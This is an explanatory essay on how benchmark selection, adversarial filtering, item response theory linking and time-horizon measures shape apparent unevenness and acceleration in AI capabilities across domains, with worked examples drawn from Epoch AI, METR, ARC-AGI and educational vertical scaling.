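The strong domain leads by 2 units throughout, yet the score gap shrinks on the full set of draft questions and grows on the filtered tests. If only the strong domain's test makers use a filter, that domain starts 27 points behind the weak one and ends 9 points ahead. Converting the scores to log-odds can't undo this, because the questions that would have shown the old system's strength are missing.

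A filter can also make a model look more even than it is. On the text-only part of the exam, o1 scored between 4.8% and 10.0% in all eight subject groups, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. o3-mini, which wasn't one of the filtering models, ranged from 5.2% in the humanities to 18.6% in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. o1's similar scores across subjects aren't evidence that its abilities are even, because the filter had removed most of the questions o1 could answer in every subject. o3-mini may still be the more uneven of the two.

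Faulty questions pass this kind of filter easily, because a model that answers correctly appears to have failed if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 4% of drafts have a wrong key and nearly all of these get through. Since fewer than one attempt in five produced a surviving question, wrong keys would make up about a fifth of the survivors. Reviewers had to catch these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if checking it would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public exam. Some of those disagreements are matters of judgement, but the filter has probably lowered the exam's effective ceiling as well as its starting scores.

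### Easy for people, hard for AI

Some test makers choose tasks that people find easier than AI does. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) follows the guideline "easy for humans, hard for AI", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) uses the same phrase for every version of the ARC visual puzzles.

For the second version, they tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people solved. They also tried to avoid puzzles that a computer can solve by searching through huge numbers of possible rules. In the 2020 contest, entries that mostly worked this way had together solved 49% of the first version's private puzzles. The new puzzles were much harder for AI, with o3 scoring 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second.

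Every puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two people, but people succeeded on only 66% of the test grids they attempted. Comparing a model's score with "100% for humans" therefore sets one model against the combined successes of many people.

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". Any new version designed to measure this gap will start with low AI scores, as the third did, however much models have improved on the previous version.

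Two smaller tests follow a similar idea. Epoch AI's *VPCT* describes a test with 100 pictures of a ball above a set of ramps. The model has to predict which of three buckets the ball will land in. Three volunteers all scored 100%. At the end of 2024, the best model scored 40%, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing.

ClockBench tests whether models can read analog clocks, which ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* calls "trivial for humans". The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that ClockBench's creator, Alek Safar, wrote 720 questions about 180 clocks. Five people averaged 89.1%, and the best of eleven models scored 13.3%. Some questions also ask for the time in another time zone or after a hand is turned by a given angle, so a low score doesn't only reflect a failure to tell the time.

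A 76-point gap on clocks is a real weakness no matter how Safar chose clocks, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are. Suppose a model can do 980 out of 1,000 everyday tasks and researchers build tests from the other 20. A profile made from those tests would make the model look bad at everyday tasks in general.

### Where new tests get built

Test makers prefer answers that a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam bans open-ended questions, and its reviewers are instructed to reject requests for a proof or a theory. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, compared with 9% for the humanities and social sciences together. This imbalance affects the headline score. On the text-only questions, o3-mini got 13.4%, but the unweighted average of its eight subject scores is 10.0%.

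Developers also favour checkable work because they can train models on it, as Toner noted. Mathematics and coding therefore attract both training and new tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses how models' scores on different tests correlate. At least seven of the twelve tests that count most towards its measure of general capability are in mathematics or programming.

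Each harder test lowers a domain's score, as in step three, while domains nobody is competing over may keep an old, easy test for years.

The number of tests per domain also affects the measured spread. Suppose a model scores 80% on every mathematics test and 30% on the only visual test. With one mathematics test, the standard deviation across tests is 25 points. With four it is 20, and with nine it is 15. The model seems to become more even as researchers publish more mathematics tests. Averaging the scores within each domain before calculating the spread avoids this problem.

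### Which tests people notice

In the same analysis, Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the top models do badly "tend to capture attention". It gives no count to support this, but the claim is plausible because a test that every model passes is less newsworthy.

If the suspicion is right, chance alone could produce some of the weaknesses people talk about. If a model's true success rate is 60% on each of 20 new 100-question tests, its lowest score will typically be about 51%. If only that test becomes famous, the model will seem to have a weak spot. On new questions of the same kind, it would probably score about 60%, and the increase could be mistaken for progress.

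Developers have the opposite incentive. Google released Gemini 3 with a table showing it ahead of other models on nineteen tests. Two analysts could get very different profiles of the same model if one collects scores from launch announcements and the other collects them from articles about AI's failures.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The choice of tests is also central to a dispute about the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's measure of task length, an index of mathematics tests, and Epoch's capabilities index, which combines dozens of tests into one number.

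Two straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch prepared the data in four different ways, but Epoch could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

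On 4 August 2026, Gregory Lewis offered a different explanation in an EA Forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as developers were releasing models that were good at those things. Lewis estimates that the newer tests average about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones, meaning that their scores rise more steeply with ability. The figure is about 2 without a statistical adjustment that shrinks such differences.

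A change in the mix of tests could look like acceleration. Suppose, for example, that reasoning always improves by 3 units a year and everything else by 1. An index with 20% of its weight on reasoning rises by 1.4 units a year, and one with 80% rises by 2.6. If the weight on reasoning shifts from 20% to 80%, the measured rate of progress nearly doubles, although no ability is improving faster.

Lewis finds some support for this explanation in the same measures that Epoch used:

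- WeirdML is a single test with fairly low discrimination, so no influx of steeper tests could have bent its trend, and the trend didn't bend.
- In the mathematics index, only one test dates from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than that of the others. The bend looks smaller than in the general index, though Lewis admits to perhaps seeing what would suit the theory.
- METR's measure joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and scores start rising faster at about the point where the short tasks run out. Longer tasks should discriminate more because they require many correct steps in a row. If a model's reliability per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%.

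Lewis calls this case "far from conclusive". The capabilities index estimates each test's discrimination, so it may already correct for the steeper tests, in which case the models' progress really did speed up. The older tests may also seem to discriminate less only because most of the results come from recent models, which score near those tests' ceilings. Lewis chose the 2024 cut-off for convenience and had to look up some of the release dates.

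Because WeirdML fits both explanations, a better check would use tests in mathematics, coding and other domains that stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, with scores in the middle of the range throughout. If new tests created the acceleration, it should disappear even from the unchanged mathematics tests. Epoch says a shortage of tests covering a wide enough range of models limits its analysis.

Epoch also warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up. If so, a single index may make a growing gap between domains look like a general acceleration. o3-mini's uneven gains on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, described in step three, also suggest such a gap.

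### Are the uneven scores an illusion?

Someone could take all this as a reason to dismiss jaggedness altogether. The argument would be:

1. People choose tests and questions partly because current models fail them.
2. They do this more in some domains than in others.
3. Tests chosen this way give lower scores than a fair sample of tasks from the same domain.
4. Nothing else explains the differences in scores between domains.
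5. Therefore, the unevenness is in the tests and not in the models.

Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI both state premise 1 openly. Premise 2 is likely for a portfolio that mixes filtered and unfiltered tests, but it doesn't hold within Humanity's Last Exam, which applies the same filter to every subject. Premise 3 is very plausible when a test first appears and becomes less so with time, because models in 2026 fail different questions than models did in 2024. These three premises support the modest conclusion that some of the measured unevenness comes from the choice of tests.

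The stronger conclusion needs premise 4, which is hard to defend. Filtering explains why a test's scores start low, but they rise only if models improve, and filtering doesn't explain why they rise quickly on one such test and slowly on another. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. In log-odds, the gain was about 2 units in a year on Humanity's Last Exam (if scores started from o1's 8%) and 6 units in 14 months on ARC-AGI-2. On ClockBench, the best model still scored only about 50% in April 2026, according to Agarwal's *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (2026).

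This difference in speed may not reflect a difference in underlying ability. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the results. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. It cites as evidence that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI. Part of the rapid rise may therefore come from practice at one kind of puzzle. But a developer could just as easily generate millions of clock faces with known times, so the ease of checking answers can't be the whole explanation.

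Comparing models gives separate evidence against premise 4. If the tests alone made scores uneven, every model should have much the same high and low points. Epoch AI found that one general dimension accounts for about half the variation in its scores. It calls the next, much smaller pattern "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models do relatively well at using computers and carrying out long tasks, and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, while GPT-5 is at the opposite end. Epoch thinks this matches Anthropic's priorities. The pattern is only borderline significant, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores, but a test that is simply harder for every model wouldn't produce it.

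The choice of tests can hide unevenness too. Few people build tests around tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, because AI would saturate such tests on the first day. Lewis imagines a bat scientist assessing people as having "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". Whether an ability looks like a gap depends on whose strengths the test makers treat as normal.

### Questions to ask about a portfolio

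Before reading a trend from a set of tests, an analyst should try to answer these questions:

- Did models' failures decide which questions went into a test? If so, which models did the makers use, and do any of them appear in the profile?
- Does every domain have a filtered test, or only some of them?
- What does the human score stand for: an average person, an expert, or at least two people out of several?
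- How many tests does each domain have, and when did each one come out?
- Which domains have no test because their answers are hard to check?
- Who put the list together, and did they know the scores when they chose?
- Could developers have trained on large numbers of similar questions?
- Does the trend keep its direction when the analyst leaves out each test in turn?

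## Step five: put old and new tests on one scale

Scores from an old test and its harder replacement can't go on the same chart without conversion. School examiners face this problem every year. *Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010) describes two pupils who each answer 20 of 30 questions correctly on a state exam in different years. If the earlier exam was slightly easier, the later pupil did better despite getting the same score.

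Linking places scores from different tests on one scale. School examiners often do this by including some of the same questions in both tests, one of several designs that Moses (2025) describes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*. AI benchmarks seldom share questions, so analysts rely on models that were tested on both. Models suit this well because a fixed version of a model doesn't tire or learn between tests.

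### How shared models connect two tests

The usual method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. The score they predict for a model is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

- C is the model's capability, a single number for its underlying ability.
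- D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

This is the curve from step two with a slope added. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty but different slopes, 0.08 for the coding test WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI-1. To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI-1.

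Suppose two tests have a slope of 1. Model X scores 88% on the old test (log-odds of 2) and 27% on the new one (log-odds of −1), so the new test is 3 units harder. Model Y takes only the new test and scores 73% (log-odds of 1). Y is therefore 2 units more capable than X, and would have scored about 98% on the old test.

In data from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam and 19% on FrontierMath. If both tests had a slope of 1, this one model's scores would place FrontierMath about 2.7 units above the mock exam in difficulty.

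In practice the slopes are unknown, and an analyst needs at least two shared models to estimate them. With exactly two, the formula can match almost any set of scores, so the analyst can't check whether it is right. More shared models make that possible, and a chain of them can connect two tests even if no model took both. Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores cover just under a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

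Linking removes the jump from step three, where the strong domain's score fell from 98% to 50% when the test changed. On the linked scale, both scores correspond to an ability of 4.

This method works only as well as the formula fits the scores. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because most scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve. The latest part of a linked series is therefore the least reliable. The curve also rises to 100%, but errors in a test's answer key can keep real scores below that. On a test with a slope of 1 and an effective ceiling of 93.5%, even a perfect model would appear to be only 2.7 units above the test's difficulty.

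### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its capabilities index. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so every model in the index has some results away from the floors and ceilings.

Someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit, as with Celsius, because the scores alone don't determine them. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because only the difference C − D matters. Dividing all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and multiplying all slopes by 10 also leaves every predicted score the same.

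Epoch sets the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's score is relative to these two. The index has no maximum, so a score such as 155 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software engineering indices keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then re-estimate the models' capabilities using only scores from the relevant domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs on mathematics tests like a typical model with a general index of 160. The general index has almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch adds 34 and makes a separate joint fit for the cybersecurity index.

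Epoch warns that the domain indices can't show which domain has progressed faster in the long term, because all of them rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Plotting the difference between two domains' indices over time therefore wouldn't show this either.

### Why a faster domain doesn't stand out

The slopes are the reason. Suppose mathematical ability rises by 3 units a year and ability in everything else rises by 1. Most of the tests are outside mathematics, so the general capability C also rises by 1 a year. If both abilities start at zero, mathematical ability is always 3C.

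Now take a mathematics test with a true slope of 1 and a difficulty of d. The log-odds of a model's score on it are

3C − d = 3(C − d/3)

The right-hand side is Ho and colleagues' formula with α = 3 and D = d/3. A fit with only one capability per model can therefore match the mathematics scores perfectly by tripling the slope and dividing the difficulty by three. Here are the results for three models released a year apart, on a mathematics test of difficulty 3.

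| Year | True ability outside mathematics | True ability in mathematics | Mathematics score | General index | Mathematics index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 50.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 95.3% | 2 | 2 |

The true lead in mathematics grows from 0 to 4 units, yet the two indices are equal every year. The mathematics index converts each score back into a capability using the tripled slope, which divides the progress in mathematics by three.

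More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether the mathematics tests are ordinary and progress is fast, or the tests are steep and progress is ordinary, because both explanations predict the same score for every model on every mathematics test. If most of the benchmarks were in mathematics instead, the general index would rise by 3 units a year and the other tests would get a slope of one third. The domain index for those tests would then also rise by 3 units a year, and the difference from mathematics would disappear again.

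The difference in pace affects the slopes, but a steeper slope can have more than one cause. ARC-AGI-1's slope is about 2.6 times WeirdML's. This may be because its puzzles are more alike in difficulty than WeirdML's tasks, so models go from failing most to solving most within a narrow range of ability. Or it may be because models' ability at visual puzzles has risen 2.6 times as fast as the ability that WeirdML tests. The dispute in step four over whether progress sped up in 2024 also depends partly on how to interpret the slopes.

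An analyst can make a partial check by comparing models from the same month. Suppose one model is one unit more capable than another outside mathematics. If the mathematics tests are three times as steep, the stronger model should lead by about 3 in log-odds on those tests. If the tests have ordinary slopes and ability in mathematics has risen faster, the lead should be closer to 1. So if slopes estimated from models of one period are much lower than slopes estimated across several years, ability in mathematics has probably risen faster. The check isn't conclusive, because a large model may beat a small one by more in mathematics than in other domains.

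Choosing anchors separately for each domain would make matters worse. If an analyst set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every domain, both models would look perfectly even, and every domain would show exactly 20 points of progress between them.

### What a domain index can still show

A steeper slope can hide a steady difference in pace, but it can't completely hide a sudden change. Suppose that in year 3 general capability reaches 3, but ability in mathematics jumps to 12 instead of 9. With the slope still at 3, the mathematics index is 4, one unit above the general index. The jump is visible, but at only a third of its true size. Refitting the slopes with the new model included would shrink it further.

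Small jumps may be noise. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting acceleration in general capability scores still gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. A domain index uses fewer tests, so an unexpected rise in a single model's score is weak evidence until later models score similarly high.

Domain indices also show how models differ. Suppose two models both have a general capability of 2, but their mathematics abilities are 6 and 4.5. Their mathematics indices are then 2 and 1.5, so the index ranks them correctly.

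Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the domain indices of Anthropic's Claude models with their general indices. In most generations, the software index is higher than the general index and the mathematics index is lower, which is consistent with the "Claudiness" from step four. The gap in mathematics may be narrowing, since the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general indices.

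The index measures Claude against other language models, so the narrowing means that Claude's profile is becoming more like the typical AI profile. It does not necessarily mean that Claude's mathematics is catching up with its coding. If every developer's models were improving faster in mathematics than in coding, Claude's two indices could become equal even as the gap between its underlying abilities widened.

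### Four abilities instead of one

A single number works especially badly when the scale also includes people. Average people score about 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and almost 100% on VPCT, the test with balls and ramps. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people from other fields score 22%, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking fits both people and models.

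An extension of Epoch's index from August 2026 gives each test-taker four abilities. Its builders added nine groups of people to the data as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a known guessing score g, a difficulty d and four loadings, which are weights for how much each ability counts. The expected score is

g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

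where the θs are the test-taker's abilities and the a's are the loadings. Because the formula adds up the weighted abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The builders named each ability, or axis, after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely. The last column gives results as of late August 2026.

| Axis | Some of the tests that define it | Leading models compared with people |
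|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Parts of GPQA, FrontierMath, a test of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group, with a probability of 85% to 95% |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, a test based on paid freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
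| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but untested |

The builders add that the science result reflects broad recall more than the ability to do research, since even an expert in one science knows little about the others.

The fit predicts left-out scores much better with four abilities than with one. This is good evidence that a single number misses real differences between test-takers, although part of the improvement probably comes from adding people, whose strengths are very different from the models'.

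The four axes still don't make speeds comparable. Tripling every ability on one axis and dividing all its loadings by three leaves every predicted score the same, so comparing a unit of fluid intelligence with a unit of agentic capability requires a further assumption.

Comparing models with the human groups helps because changing an axis's units doesn't affect whether a model has passed a group. An analyst could say that models passed experts at science before they passed them at visual puzzles, however each axis is scaled. But this requires reliable estimates of where the groups fall on each axis, and there is little data for that.

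Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the fit has to estimate four abilities. When the builders ran it without further assumptions, different runs produced different sets of axes. They therefore added two assumptions:

- On every axis, experts are at least as good as skilled generalists, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members.
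- Within a family of models, each release is probably better than the one before, by an amount that grows with the time between them.

With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes. But four of them reached a second solution, which explains the scores equally well and places the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. The biggest difference is on the agentic axis, where the second solution places people much lower. In the first solution, the leading models pass committees of experts by about mid-2027 if the trend continues, while in the second they are about to pass every human group.

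On fluid intelligence, the second solution puts the leading models below average people. That is hard to reconcile with the models' raw scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were already above 90% in July. The position of experts on this axis is uncertain in both solutions because the human data include no scores for individual domain experts on either version of ARC-AGI or on VPCT. Their position therefore depends heavily on the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists. The forecast that models will reach the expert level in spring 2027 also depends on this assumption.

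No model released after mid-2024 has results on the eight benchmarks that most purely define the question-answering axis, and most of the models that do have results already scored around 90%. Newer models' positions on the axis therefore come from the assumption about model families instead of test results. The builders leave this axis out of their forecasts, and an analyst should leave it out of any measure of spread.

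The formula also has a floor for guessing but no ceiling below 100%. Suppose 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and the best models of three successive years all score 90%. The fit can only attribute the missing 10 points to questions that are too hard for these models. The test then looks harder or less sensitive than it is, and the models seem to have stopped improving. If this happens in the strongest domain, the others appear to catch up. The builders suggest adding a ceiling for each benchmark as a next step.

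### Do high correlations mean even abilities?

One argument for using a single number is that different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are exactly opposite. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

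A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so the small difference between these figures does not show that AI abilities are fairly even. In the example where mathematics improves three times as fast as everything else, each new model is better at everything, so the correlation is exactly 1 even though the gap between mathematics and the other abilities keeps growing.

Long time ranges also raise correlations, as Epoch acknowledges. Its data for METR's measure of task length run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

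Suppose there are six models, two from each of three years. Every newer model beats every older one on both a mathematics test and a coding test, but within each year the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding.

| Year | Model | Rank in mathematics | Rank in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A | 6 | 5 |
| 2021 | B | 5 | 6 |
| 2023 | C | 4 | 3 |
| 2023 | D | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | E | 2 | 1 |
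| 2025 | F | 1 | 2 |

The rank correlation across all six is 0.83, higher than Epoch's median for tests in the same category. Within every year it is −1.

An analyst who wants to know whether models that are better at mathematics are also better at coding should therefore compare models released within a few months of each other. The smaller sample makes the result noisier, and five shared models are already very few. Even then, the correlation shows whether models have similar profiles, not how uneven those profiles are.

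### Do pupils grow apart?

For about a century, education researchers have studied the related question of whether pupils become more alike or more different as they go through school. In arithmetic tests from 1916, Woody assumed that the spread was the same in every grade. *Variance in Mathematics and Reading across Grades* recounts that Thurstone reanalysed the data in 1928 and found a "striking increase" in the spread from lower to higher grades.

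Pupils in different grades take different tests, so comparing them requires a vertical scale, which covers the tests for several grades. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs shows how to build one with simulated pupils. Each grade answers 20 questions, and neighbouring grades share 10 of them. The distance between third and fourth grade, for example, is how much easier the shared questions are for fourth-graders. Adding up these distances places all the grades on one scale.

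Whether the spread among pupils grew with grade turned out to depend on the scaling method. *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) reports that the spread grew with grade on the older kinds of scale. On scales built with item response theory from the same or comparable data, it stayed constant or even shrank, as Yen found in 1986. *Item Response Theory, Vertical Scaling, and Something's Awry* (Clemans, 1993) describes a series of reading tests whose publisher switched from Thurstone's scaling to item response theory. The spread had grown with grade under Thurstone's scaling, but under item response theory it was largest in first grade and then shrank.

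Schulz and Nicewander show how this can happen with one of the older scales, grade equivalents. A pupil who performs like the median fourth-grader gets a 4, so the median rises by one unit per grade. In their simulation, ability has the same standard deviation in every grade, but average learning slows as pupils get older. Each later grade therefore covers a smaller range of ability, and the same difference in ability between two pupils counts as more grades. As a result, the standard deviation in grade equivalents rises from 0.68 in first grade to 2.0 in twelfth.

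The method behind Epoch's domain indices similarly fixes their overall pace in advance. Neither scale can show whether that pace is really constant or equal across subjects.

The same thing happens with height, which people can measure directly. Schulz and Nicewander converted the heights of 160 boys to "age equivalents", so that a boy as tall as the median ten-year-old gets a 10.

| Age | Standard deviation in centimetres | Standard deviation in age equivalents |
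|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

Between 14 and 18, the boys' heights in centimetres become more alike as the late growers catch up. In age equivalents, their spread more than doubles, because the median boy is barely growing by 18 and a few centimetres count as several years. Most people would trust the centimetres for height, but ability has no obvious equivalent to centimetres.

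Schulz and Nicewander mention that estimation problems could partly explain the marked decreases in spread that Yen found in the 1980s. A later review, Dadey and Briggs's *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (2012), compared the vertical scales of 16 US states for grades 3 to 8. The spread tended to shrink in 9 of the 16 states for reading and in only 5 for mathematics, and most of the decreases were very small.

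Growth still varied widely between states. From third to fourth grade, average reading scores rose by between 0.33 and 1.29 standard deviations. Dadey and Briggs tried to explain such differences with identifiable features of the scales, such as the statistical model and the season of the test, but these explained almost none of the differences in reading.

*The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* tests this more directly, because it builds eight vertical scales from the same Colorado pupils' reading data. The choice of method stretched or compressed the pupils' apparent growth, but on all eight scales growth slowed in higher grades and the spread of scores showed little sign of shrinking.

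AI analysts can do the same by building several linked scales from one set of scores and checking which trends keep the same direction on all of them. They can, for example, vary the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. The data therefore give little reason to prefer either shape, even though a rise from 90% to 98% counts for a different amount on each.

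The choice of tests can also affect the result. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, their estimate of annual progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, with a central value of 0.55. That suggests the general trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. A domain index based on only two or three tests could change far more.

Agreement between such variants is reassuring only if they differ in ways that could change the result. All eight Colorado scales used item response theory, and an older kind of scale might have shown the spread growing. Changing the curve or dropping a few tests also doesn't solve the problem of the slopes. If one domain steadily improves faster than another, that difference can disappear in every variant.

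School scales also connect grades only within one subject, so a reading scale and a mathematics scale don't show whether a pupil has learned more reading than mathematics. Linked AI benchmarks have the same limit. They can extend a mathematics or coding series from an old test to a new one, but comparing how fast the two have risen requires a unit that means the same thing in both, and shared models can't supply one.

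## Step six: try scales with no fixed maximum

Percentages stop at 100, and linked scales have no unit that means the same thing in two domains. Measuring ability by how long tasks take people might solve both problems, because tasks can always get longer and an hour of human work is the same unit for coding as for spreadsheets.

### How a time horizon works

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The length is how long a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve for each model:

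chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β is a slope. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

METR's tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have an average slope of about 0.6. With that slope, a model has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon and a 65% chance if the task is half as long as that horizon. Its 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which agrees with the measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). That paper introduced the horizon measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

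### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time-horizon measure beyond METR's own tasks. It covers nine benchmarks that had public scores for many models and for which METR could estimate how long people need. Some of these estimates were rough. For one set of mathematics problems, for example, a METR researcher attempted questions and recorded the times.

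If a benchmark had results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks, METR estimated h and β together. If it had only an overall percentage, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that percentage.

The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, competitive programming, contest mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, two tests of operating a computer or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed by a different method, doubled about every 20 months.

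METR couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon for video understanding because the length of a video hardly predicts how hard the questions are. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The time people need to answer the questions might have been a better measure of difficulty, but METR had no data on it. Until someone collects that data, a profile in minutes has to leave out video understanding.

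The figure for computer use is also uncertain. OSWorld published only overall scores, so METR had to assume its slope, and a wrong slope can cause large errors. Suppose every task in a test takes a person ten minutes and a model scores 95%. The model's horizon is five hours if the slope is 0.6, but 55 minutes if the slope is 1.2. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a slope well above 0.6, where the shortcut of assuming a slope gave o4-mini a horizon that was much too long.

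The short horizons may partly reflect poor mouse control. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also very short on WebArena, which lets models read a web page's structure as text.

Horizons can differ as much within a domain as between domains. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR-style estimates of the horizon at 80% success are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. These estimates are extrapolated from Epoch's capabilities index, so the ratios are very rough, but they are close to the low end of METR's range for the ratio of software horizons to computer-use horizons. An analyst who replaced benchmark tasks with everyday office work in only one domain could create or remove most of the measured spread.

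In August 2026, METR's main page still pointed readers to the July 2025 comparison. METR warns that the comparison includes hardly any domains with short horizons, so it can't show whether weak domains usually catch up.

### The same trend in three units

Suppose software starts with a horizon of 100 minutes and computer use with 2 minutes, and both double every four months. The last column of the table uses METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 to compare success rates on tasks that take a person an hour.

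| Year | Software horizon | Computer-use horizon | Ratio | Gap in minutes | Gap in success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 min | 2 min | 50 | 98 | 56 points |
| 1 | 800 min | 16 min | 50 | 784 | 66 points |
| 2 | 6,400 min | 128 min | 50 | 6,272 | 32 points |
| 3 | 51,200 min | 1,024 min | 50 | 50,176 | 8 points |

The gap between the two domains grows without limit when measured in minutes, but their ratio never changes. On one-hour tasks, they converge after the first year. Removing the maximum eliminates this false convergence, but the analyst still has to choose between minutes and ratios.

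The choice matters even more if the domains improve at different speeds. If computer use doubles every four months and software every six, the ratio halves every year, but the gap in minutes keeps growing for about five years, then disappears within seven months.

Minutes are the right unit for an employer who wants to know how much more work a model can take over in one domain than in another, but they are a poor unit for ability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. That upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

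Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty relative to their skill. For example, METR's staff were about ten times faster than contractors at tasks from maintaining METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as able. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself, and an analyst should compare domains by the ratio of their horizons.

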